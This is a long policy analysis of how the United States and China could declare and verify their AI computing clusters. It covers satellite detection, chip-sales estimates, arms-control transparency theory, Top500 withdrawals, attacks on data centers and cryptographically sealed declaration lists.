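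A wrong guess about a site's chips can distort an estimate of its computing capacity more than any error in counting fans. Alibaba's Zhangbei site uses almost exactly as much power as Horinger but, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* entry, has well under half the computing capacity. Epoch AI thinks the site has H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, Zhangbei's electricity could run 130,000 H100s, which would have four times the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates for the site.

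Satellite images are also better for following a known site than for finding a new one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that recent commercial images are harder to get than old ones, and that a finished data center changes little from month to month. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news or company announcements before looking for it in satellite images. Governments have their own satellites, but their analysts still have to decide which large buildings to examine closely.

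Thermal images can help show whether a data center is running, but not what it is computing. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones, which American researchers can do in Tennessee but could hardly do in Inner Mongolia. Baker and colleagues list infrared satellite images as one possible way to find hidden data centers, especially if inspectors can then visit the suspect buildings.

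### Permits, power records and company statements

Public records contain a lot of information about American sites. Data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and many local governments put the applications online. These can include blueprints, the address, the owner's name, and the number and capacity of the generators. The capacity of the backup generators used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but many of the largest new sites install far fewer generators than they would need to run at full capacity.

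Electricity records can show when a large new customer connects to the grid, but they don't cover power that a site generates itself. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes Colossus 2 as running on its own gas turbines and batteries. But turbines are easy to see. At the original Colossus site in Memphis, the authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35.

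Companies also disclose a good deal themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, SpaceX's stock market filing gives processor counts and megawatts for successive phases of the site. Press releases are less reliable. On April 21, 2025, the data center company Khazna announced that the steel structures of a new site in the United Arab Emirates were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were unfinished, and FAS concluded that the announcement was wrong.

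Chinese paperwork is less extensive but can be revealing. A local government notice in September 2026 helped Epoch AI date the completion of a building at Horinger. Local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai have approved data centers in which companies planned to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. American officials can use these approvals to choose which sites to examine, though the approvals don't prove that anyone obtained the chips.

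Beijing can learn more from public records about American clusters than Washington can about Chinese ones. Anyone can look up the location, power and approximate chip count of Colossus 2. Epoch AI has similar satellite evidence for what appears to be China's largest site, but marks its identification of the chips' owner and user as speculative. The difference is smaller for tenants, because American companies often keep secret who rents which data center.

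### Counting chips by their sales

Estimates based on sales start with how many chips exist and who bought them. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers supply about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending figures, according to the *Methodology* (2026) for its chip-ownership data. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. It could trace another 1.1 million only as far as China, and it attributed the remaining 3.4 million or so to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

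These accounts include chips at sites too small to identify by satellite. But they rarely show where a chip is, and analysts also have to estimate the production of Chinese chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments of Ascend AI chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Cottier and Bye use a total of about 1.5 million for the two main models by the end of March 2026. The figures are fairly consistent, although they may not be independent.

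Smuggling is a much larger source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000. The difference between the low and high estimates is more than ten times the capacity of the site at Ulanqab.

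China's own statistics may leave out many smuggled chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a national total of 788 EFLOPS (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, in 16-bit arithmetic) for June 2025. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of that year, or about 1.05 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that by then China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and domestic production, and nearly two million including smuggled chips. The national figures would be about this low if they omitted smuggled chips, but the difference could also come from different ways of counting.

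New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from fabrication to its data center, because so few factories make advanced chips. If that worked, governments would only have to search for the chips that existed when the agreement began. Many of those have passed through resellers and smugglers, so the original sales records no longer show who has them. New sites are also easier to count, because building a large campus involves months of visible construction, while chips already installed in an ordinary building are much harder to detect by satellite.

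### What intelligence agencies could add

Spies, intercepted communications and whistleblowers could reveal things that images and sales records don't show, such as who uses a cluster and for what. How much American agencies already know is secret. IFP recommends that the agencies improve their analysis of foreign AI development and "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring". Neither step would require China's consent, and both would be useful with or without a declaration.

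ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using computing power without something like requiring sellers to identify their customers. It also expresses hope that the government has a credible secret estimate. Neither IFP nor ChinaTalk can see classified work, so their recommendations are only weak evidence of a gap in American intelligence.

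Chinese intelligence may also be able to gather information through shared data centers. An article in Lawfare warns that an American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant, which Chinese law could require to help the intelligence services. The main danger is model theft, but a tenant could also learn something about the equipment in the building.

### Whether a large cluster could go unnoticed

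A very large cluster would be hard to hide for long. At Ulanqab's efficiency, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 180 megawatts, more than twice as much as at Colossus 2. Because Huawei's chips need so much power, a Chinese cluster that uses them is easier to find than an equally capable American one. A government would also have many chances to photograph a site during construction. Colossus 2 took almost eight months from the start of land clearing to its first working cluster, and Horinger's first building took 20 months.

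Published estimates differ on how well smaller sites can be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite searches could reliably find sites down to 10 megawatts, while Epoch AI says it may have missed many sites below 100 megawatts in its own work so far. A major intelligence service with its own satellites should do better than Epoch AI, but it is uncertain how close it could get to the 10-megawatt limit. It would be looking for relatively few sites, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide.

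Several detection methods become less effective below 10 megawatts. There are more buildings to check, and each looks more ordinary. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and attract less publicity, which leaves fewer leads for human intelligence. The amount of computation chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a 10-megawatt site could hold about four times as much computing capacity in three years as it can now.

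These estimates also assume that clusters look roughly like commercial data centers. A cluster that a state hid would be harder to find, and nobody can infer the odds of finding it from how often researchers find sites that their owners advertise. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine satellite images with open sources, equipment suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites, though neither government could send inspectors without an agreement.

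### How much a declaration would add

Beijing would learn little from a list of the very largest American sites beyond exact chip counts and the names of some tenants. It would learn more from a list that included smaller sites, because public inventories of those are the least complete. It would learn even more from a list that covered military and intelligence clusters.

Washington would gain more from a Chinese list. It already knows, or could easily find out, where the biggest sites are. But an honest declaration would identify owners and chip models that analysts now have to guess, and would reduce uncertainty about smuggled chips. It would also make undeclared clusters easier to search for, because analysts could set aside the declared sites and compare the declared total with estimates of China's chip supply.

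Each side could check part of the other's list without inspectors. If Beijing omitted a site as large as the one at Ulanqab, American officials would almost certainly notice. They could also check the declared power of any large site against its cooling equipment. Chip counts would be much harder to check. If Horinger holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and Beijing declared 50,000, the false figure would fall well within Epoch AI's margin of error, and Washington would need an inspector or a source inside the site to prove it wrong.

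Annual declarations would go out of date especially quickly for the largest sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the world's largest cluster would have more than three times the capacity of the previous year's largest by the time states filed again.

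## What harm a declaration could do to the side that makes it

A government that receives a list of its rival's clusters can check whether it is true, but it can also use the list to look for weaknesses, tighten sanctions or speed up its own construction. Political scientists have studied this problem in arms control, and much of what they found applies to clusters.

### The least transparency that works and the most that is safe

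States keep paying for arms races even though an agreement to stop would save both sides money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access. But the other side may also use that access to learn things that would help it in a conflict.

In their basic model, one state might arm in secret and another tries to detect it. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, the first state will keep its promise not to arm if

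[p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here *t* is transparency, the probability that the other state detects an attempt to arm, and *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds in a given period. The cheater gains *G* from success, trying costs *k*, and the two sides save *S* by avoiding the race. The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating comes to light, because in the model everyone notices a successful attempt but a failed one may go undetected.

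This sets a minimum for transparency, which rises when cheating would work faster or pay more. There is also a maximum. Beyond a certain point, the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the two sides need cooperative monitoring, they can agree only when

least transparency that deters cheating ≤ most transparency that is safe to allow

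Two governments could both want the agreement and still fail to reach it if any monitoring strict enough to reassure one side that the other wasn't cheating would endanger the side being monitored. This is most likely when the weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian equipment, and when inspectors looking for it would come across other secrets.

States can avoid the problem if their satellites and spies already see enough. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to making military planes. Outsiders can also watch the largest clusters being built. But the same chips can do civilian or military work, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*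 that states don't want arms control to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology.

Good design can also reduce the harm. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

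A declaration without any limit on clusters needs less transparency than one with a limit, because there is no ban to break and so less to gain from cheating. But it also saves neither side the cost of the race. Each government would get only the other's list in return for its own, so even a modest risk could deter it from declaring.

### National shares of computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the most recent estimate of national shares, from October 2026. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Other estimates of China's share differ mainly because they count different things.

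Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI capacity at about 11%, based on Epoch AI's data on who owns the chips. It measures capacity in electrical power, which probably overstates China's share of computing power because Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* explains that the data count chips by owner, not user, and that the Chinese figures leave out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates all the computing power China can use, including chips it rents abroad, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is 14% of the world total of about 20 million.

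| Estimate | US share | China's share | What it counts | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 72% | About 10% | Chips located in each country | Chips rented abroad |
| Europe 2031 | Not given | About 11% | Power capacity of chips each country owns | Smuggled and rented chips |
| ChinaTalk | Not given | About 14% (range 9–24%) | Chips owned, smuggled or rented | None intended, but the range is wide |
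| UN scientific panel | About 75% | About 15% | The 500 largest AI supercomputers | Smaller systems |

The Chinese figures are less certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on China's verified clusters as lower bounds because the country reveals little about its computing infrastructure. The numbers also go out of date quickly because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

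### Why chips do not settle capability

A rival that knew exactly how many chips a country had would still not know how good its AI was. The formula for the size of a training run can be rearranged to give its length:

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × 86,400)

If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and achieved 40% of that in practice, a country with 100,000 chips would need about 289 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while a country with a million would need about 29.

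Suppose that training methods become ten times more efficient each year, and that the country with fewer chips is one year ahead in methods. It can then train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes its 100,000 chips 29 days, so its lead in methods cancels out its tenfold disadvantage in chips.

The real gap of seven to one would be a little easier to offset. If methods improve tenfold each year, as IFP's analysts think they may, a lead of about ten months would be enough. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the lead would have to be nearly two years. China shows no sign of such a lead, since the best American models are several months ahead.

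A list of clusters would therefore leave out methods, which may be the more valuable secret, but a rival could still work out something about them. If Beijing declared the cluster that had trained a well-known Chinese model, American analysts could estimate how much computation the training took, and from that how efficient the developer's methods were. Coe and Vaynman warn that voluntary reports can allow inferences of this kind.

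### What the weaker side risks

A weaker state may not want others to see how weak it is. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war material were dangerously low. British ministers feared that if France saw "the bareness of the cupboard", it would stop relying on Britain's guarantee against a German attack. China also has partners to impress, but they can already read public estimates of its computing power, so an official figure would probably do only modest damage.

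A list could do more harm by showing Washington which sanctions work. Huawei's output of AI chips depends heavily on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. If China declared its chips by type each year, American officials could compare the number of new Huawei chips with the number they thought Huawei had enough memory to make. They would conclude that their controls were working and worth keeping if the declared number was low, and would look for a leak if it was high.

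Declaring restricted American chips would be even more awkward for China. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a state facility that continues to obtain Nvidia products despite export controls. If China declared the site's chip models, it would officially confirm or contradict that report.

Exposure can harm the companies involved. On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department added the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six other entities to a trade blacklist, citing the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The seven now need a US license to buy such chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) indicates that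 the action also reached a subsidiary of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. In September, the research group C4ADS (2026) had described Megaspeed's ownership as opaque and, citing press reports, put its imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found its evidence of diverted chips in trade data and six months of government records, and a complete list from Beijing would make such work much easier.

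Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad has also become more sensitive. Until November 19, 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use advanced chips in foreign data centers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remote access rule that took effect that day requires a license for advanced chips if they are for data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires a license to send such chips to Singapore and four other countries, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.

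In October, a Chinese declaration of rented clusters would have listed mostly lawful contracts. By December, American officials could have used the same list to decide which foreign data centers to check for licenses. Washington would still want rented capacity included, but Beijing now has an equally good reason to leave it out.

### The supercomputers that left the Top500

China's supercomputing centers have already faced a similar choice. Since 1993, the Top500 project has ranked the world's most powerful supercomputers using standard test results that operators submit voluntarily. Chinese machines repeatedly took first place between 2010 and 2017. Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) recounts that in 2015 Washington stopped American companies from supplying four Chinese institutions connected with Tianhe-2, which led the ranking at the time. The United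 States later blacklisted more Chinese supercomputing organizations.

China's leading new machines then stopped appearing on the list. insideHPC (2025) dates this to 2017, while *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026) says China stopped submitting systems in 2023. Chinese institutions may have withheld their best machines first and the others later.

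The evidence about why China keeps its most powerful supercomputers off the Top500 list is indirect but fairly consistent. In South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, an unnamed Chinese scientist blames the worsening relationship with the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, Top500 co-founder Jack Dongarra has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit results and that the aim was to avoid American attention. insideHPC calls fear of further sanctions the consensus explanation. It adds that a Chinese ranking of the country's top 100 systems also omits the most powerful machines, so even a list controlled by Chinese experts did not seem safe enough.

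In June 2026, China returned to the Top500 with LineShine, which entered the list in first place. LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors, so Washington could not easily punish its owners by cutting off parts. Its designers still did not disclose who made the processors or how, according to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*. They revealed a machine relatively safe from sanctions but withheld the detail most useful for designing new sanctions. LineShine was still first in November, when China had 18 systems on the list and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

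Something other than fear of sanctions may explain LineShine's appearance on the list. Its designers told Dongarra that they had built it without government funding and so felt free to enter it, and they may simply have wanted recognition. Fear of sanctions also doesn't explain every absence from the list, since most of the big American cloud companies don't submit their AI clusters and have no American sanctions to worry about.

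Even so, the reaction to LineShine suggests that the fear was reasonable. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation called for stronger American controls on ordinary processors, which he described as a loophole in the current rules. Exchanging cluster lists confidentially would not remove that fear, because the US government would still receive the data.

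### What the stronger side risks

The United States has less to fear from sanctions than from a rival's response to its strength. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that a strong state may hide its forces, even at the risk of war, because an opponent that knew about them would counter them effectively. An official American list could similarly help Chinese officials argue for a larger computing budget, and it might show them where American companies were about to expand.

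The risk that an American declaration would spur China to build faster seems small at present. Chinese leaders already know that they are far behind, and the public inventories describe the largest American sites in detail. Even if alarmed, China couldn't add computing power very quickly while memory and manufacturing equipment limit it. In its commentary, Xinhua presents LineShine as a response to American sanctions and says each round of them has strengthened China's resolve. State media have an interest in saying this, but being denied chips plausibly spurs China on more than learning the exact size of the American lead would.

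The risk would be greater for clusters that are not already public, especially military ones. It would also grow if China overcame its shortage of chips, because it could then respond to an American expansion within a year or two. Publishing the clusters' locations creates separate dangers, including sabotage.

### Whether disclosure would calm fears

Secrecy can also harm the side that keeps it, because a rival may imagine something worse than the truth. Iraq, for example, had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

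China's absence from the Top500 had a milder effect of the same kind. Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers* quotes Dongarra, who said while the American machine Frontier led the list that China had faster computers and had "just not submitted the results". He may have been right, but without results nobody could say how much faster they were or at which tasks. LineShine's results let experts explain at once that China did not have the world's fastest AI computer. On a test closer to AI work, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, less than half the score of the American machine El Capitan, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

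Cluster declarations could do the same on a larger scale. ChinaTalk's 90% range for China's computing power runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. A cautious American planner might assume the top figure. If the central estimate of 2.8 million is right and Washington believed China's declaration, the planner's worst case would fall by two million H100-equivalents, more than the capacity of the world's largest data center.

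A Chinese declaration would reassure Washington only if Washington believed it. A low figure would be the most reassuring but the least credible, because Beijing would report the same figure if it were hiding chips. A high figure would be easier to believe but wouldn't reassure Washington. Inspections could help verify the figure, but Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear them in Iraq, where the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

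An American declaration would reassure China less, because the American lead is real. It might dispel a rumor of a huge secret government cluster if Beijing believed the list was complete.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state will reveal any information it would gain by revealing, with or without an agreement. By that logic, Beijing would already have published a detailed account of its clusters if it expected to gain by calming American fears. Its silence may only mean that it doesn't expect Washington to believe the figures. But it could also mean that Chinese leaders would rather have Washington overestimate their computing power than know which export controls are working.

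## National totals compared with lists of sites

A government that worries about how a rival could use its declaration might still agree to one that reveals less. Negotiators could choose national totals, a list of sites or something in between. The table compares five forms of declaration.

| Form | What the rival learns | How anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| National total | The country's overall computing power | Compare it with estimates from chip sales |
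| Total in bands | Also how much of that power is in clusters of each size | Also compare the top bands with satellite images |
| Count of sites above a threshold | How many large sites there are, but not how large | Compare it with the number of large sites in satellite images |
| Confidential site list | Only what the international body reports | The body's inspectors visit the sites |
| Shared site list | The location and size of every declared cluster | The rival uses its own satellites and spies, and inspectors can visit |

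### Two countries with a million chips each

Imagine two countries that each declare one million chips. Country A has 600,000 of them at one site and the rest in 40 clusters of 10,000. Country B has ten sites with 100,000 each. With the training-time formula and the same assumptions as before (10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, of which 40% is achieved), the forms compare as follows:

| | Country A | Country B |
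|---|---|---|
| National total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chips in clusters above 250,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Sites with at least 100,000 chips | 1 | 10 |
| Time for a 10²⁷ FLOP run at the largest site | 48 days | 289 days |

The national totals do not show the difference in training time. The count of sites is more misleading, because it makes Country B look ten times as strong. A total split into bands by cluster size shows how concentrated Country A's chips are without giving an address.

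The difference shrinks if developers can train one model across several sites. If Country B linked six of its sites and lost a fifth of their speed, it would finish the run in 60 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. The easier this becomes, the more a country's total matters relative to how its chips are distributed. A list of only the largest sites would then leave out much of what a rival needs to know.

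National totals are hard to check. If outside estimates can be wrong by 20%, a country could own 1.2 million chips and declare only a million without being challenged. The undeclared 200,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. Satellites would probably reveal a single site holding all of them, since it would need about 200 megawatts, but splitting them into 20 clusters of 10,000 would bring each cluster close to the size at which satellite searches become unreliable. An error of 20% is also optimistic for China, since ChinaTalk's range runs from 36% below its central estimate to 71% above it.

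Analysts have better records of who owns chips than of where the chips are. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner but only 15% of them to a facility. (Epoch AI's database of sites has grown since.) *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a census could reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips and export controls already require them to keep records. This is a good reason to expect an accurate American total but a weaker reason to expect an accurate Chinese one, because smugglers don't keep such records for inspectors.

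A site list gives inspectors places to visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that they look for a random sample of the chips on the list. If the owner had secretly moved a tenth of the chips elsewhere, a sample of 30 would miss this only about 4% of the time. Ansari considers physical inspection usable today and limited mainly by the labor it requires. That limit would matter little if the list covered only the largest sites. But sampling can't find chips that were never on the list.

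### Which figures each side would rather keep

The United States would lose little by declaring a national total, because analysts can already estimate it from company accounts. American officials would be more reluctant to list smaller sites, especially military ones.

For China, by contrast, declaring a national total may do more harm than listing a few famous data centers, even though the total looks like the milder request. Outsiders know much less about China's total than about its largest sites, and an honest total would help American officials judge their export controls even without any addresses.

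China could reveal less by declaring its total in H100-equivalents instead of by chip model, which would hide how many chips came from Huawei and how many from Nvidia. The total would still be useful to Washington. A total declared in bands of H100-equivalents seems the best option that leaves out addresses, though American officials would have to accept that they could check little of it below the top band.

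### Addresses as targets

An attacker could use any list of sites to choose targets. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, counts three damaged facilities and reports that the strikes were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* says it is highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose.

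Ten days later, a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for Iran's armed forces. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that on the same day an outlet affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. By early August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers there, according to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon said it could not recover the data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. On November 30, a senior Iranian official said Iran could attack US-linked data centers if the United States ordered more strikes, according to *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*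 (Cook, 2026).

The Amazon sites served banks, delivery apps and other ordinary cloud customers. But in April the Revolutionary Guard also threatened a planned AI cluster, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, in a video that used satellite imagery of the site. Iran found the campus without a declaration, so listing large commercial campuses in a registry would tell an attacker little new.

A list of sites would help an attacker more where the locations are still secret. The Intercept (2026) reports that Amazon does not disclose where it runs the cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon. Details beyond the address could also help an attacker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, points out that destroying some of the cooling units can take a data center offline, so a site diagram would be more dangerous than a chip count. Naming a military user might also give an attacker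 a legal argument, since a data center used mainly for military purposes can be a lawful target in war. States could limit these dangers by declaring only location, chip count and power.

The Gulf strikes are imperfect evidence about the United States and China, because a missile attack by either on the other's territory would risk nuclear war. Sabotage and spying are more likely. A list of sites ranked by size would suggest where a country trains its most valuable models, which would help a foreign intelligence service decide whose employees to try to recruit.

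States could pair a list with a promise not to attack the sites on it. India and Pakistan have done this for nuclear installations, exchanging lists each January since 1992. Their agreement doesn't let either country inspect the other's sites, but the exchange has continued through several military crises.

### Sealed lists

A state can use cryptography to hand over a complete list of sites that the other side cannot yet read. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a scheme for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018). The United States wanted a full list of the country's nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets if talks collapsed.

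The design uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Nobody should be able to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts that produce the same string. A state would seal its declaration in four steps:

1. It lays a grid over its map and writes an entry for every grid point, stating which site is there or that there is none.
2. It adds a random number to each entry, so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents, and hashes the result.
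3. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one string remains.
4. It gives that string to the other side.

The final string commits the state to every entry, because a change to any of them would produce a different string. To reveal one entry, the state hands over its text, its random number and the neighboring hashes needed to recalculate the final string. The other side repeats the calculation, and if the result matches, the entry was in the original declaration. It learns nothing about the remaining entries, not even how many contain sites.

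A grid covering North Korea at intervals of one minute of latitude and longitude has 151,200 points. At the same spacing, a rectangle around China would have about eight million, which a computer could handle easily. Opening one entry would take only 24 neighboring hashes.

Washington and Beijing could exchange such strings at the start of talks and open entries as the talks progressed. They would probably begin with sites that are already public, which would be safe but prove little. Philippe and colleagues note that random selection would inspire more confidence. Suppose a country's sealed list had 50 entries, five of them false. Inspectors who opened ten entries at random and visited the sites would have a 69% chance of finding at least one false entry. But if they chose ten new sites each year, they would know all 50 addresses after five years, and the addresses would stay accurate because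 data centers don't move. Sealing a list delays disclosure, which is useful mainly because either country can stop opening entries if relations collapse.

The sealed list also helps detect omissions. If American analysts suspected a hidden cluster, they could send Beijing the coordinates, and Beijing would open the entry for that grid point alone. If the entry described a cluster, inspectors could visit it later. If the entry was empty, Beijing would have to allow a special inspection or look guilty. This gives a state a reason to list everything from the start. But it works only for places the other side already suspects, and the host learns from each challenge something about what foreign intelligence has noticed. The agreement would also have to limit the number of challenges, because a country that could ask about every grid point could learn the whole list.

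Clusters change much faster than North Korean nuclear sites, so a sealed list would need frequent updates. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system that handles such updates. Each warhead gets a chain of sealed records, one for each move or inspection, and nobody can rewrite an earlier record without breaking the chain. With each update, the state supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the change obeyed the treaty's rules without revealing the change itself. Researchers demonstrated a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

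A state could use the same kind of proof to show that the entries on a sealed list add up to its published national total. Inspectors could then sample those entries while most addresses stayed secret.

Two weaknesses would remain. Perry's system draws on databases that the United States and Russia already keep of their own warheads, and each has strong reasons to keep its database accurate. The US government has no comparable inventory of privately owned AI clusters, and sealing a list would not correct its errors. The secrecy also depends on the hash function. Perry combines an American function and a Russian one, so that the system stays secure if either does, and negotiators could do the same with China's national standard. If mathematicians found a way to make two texts produce the same string, the states could reseal their lists with a stronger function. But if someone learned to work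 back from the string to the text, resealing would not help, because the rival would still have the old string.

### International bodies that keep secrets

A state could instead give the readable list to an international body and rely on its staff to keep it confidential. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study a related problem in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). Governments often withhold evidence that others are breaking rules because disclosing it would expose intelligence sources or commercial secrets. Carnegie and Carson argue that international organizations able to protect such evidence receive more of it and so enforce rules better, in fields including nuclear proliferation and trade.

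Their argument applies most directly to finding undeclared clusters. American officials could give the body the coordinates of an undeclared site in confidence instead of confronting Beijing and exposing their sources. The body could then request an inspection without saying who had tipped it off. But it would depend on tips from countries with good intelligence services, and Beijing might see it as an instrument of those countries.

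A state's own list is harder to protect than evidence it passes on about a third country, because the government chooses each piece of evidence it shares, while a leak of the complete list would expose every listed site at once. Beijing would worry most about a leak to Washington, and could cite the American infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq. The body could store the list offline, split it so that no inspector saw all of it, and let states reject individual inspectors. The confidentiality rules for chemical weapons declarations are one possible model.

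Strict secrecy also makes the declaration less reassuring. If the body reported only that China's list was consistent with its inspections, American officials would have to trust the inspectors' competence as well as their honesty. They would probably demand to see the evidence for at least the largest sites. A shared list would be simpler for those sites, since most of their addresses are already known. Confidential or sealed entries make more sense for smaller civilian sites that foreign satellites may not have found.

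### Clusters that involve several countries

Every form in the table requires a rule about which clusters a state declares, such as those on its territory, those its companies own or those its companies use. Suppose a Chinese company rents 100,000 chips in Malaysia from an American owner. The registry would show 300,000 chips if all three governments included the cluster in their totals, and none if each left it to the others.

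A single project can involve companies from several countries. TechSpot lists the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, the Emirati company G42 and the Japanese company SoftBank as participants in Stargate's Abu Dhabi campus. The first phase of the campus could hold roughly 100,000 chips.

The country where the chips are should file the main entry, because its authorities can enter the building, demand the owner's records and admit inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also finds that the location of chips matters more for verification than who owns or uses them. But location is a poor guide to what a country's companies can do, so each entry should also give the nationality of the owner and of any tenant above the threshold, and the registry should keep separate totals by location, owner and user. In the example, Malaysia's total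 by location, the American total by ownership and the Chinese total by use would each rise by 100,000. Nobody would add the three totals together, because they count the same chips.

The governments of a cluster's owner and tenant should file matching entries. If Malaysia listed a Chinese tenant and China listed nothing, the body would know whom to ask. A bilateral exchange would have no Malaysian entry, so Washington and Beijing would each have to list the foreign clusters their companies own or rent. Washington could check Beijing's list of rented clusters against American owners' records, but it would have no such records for a cluster owned by a company in Singapore.

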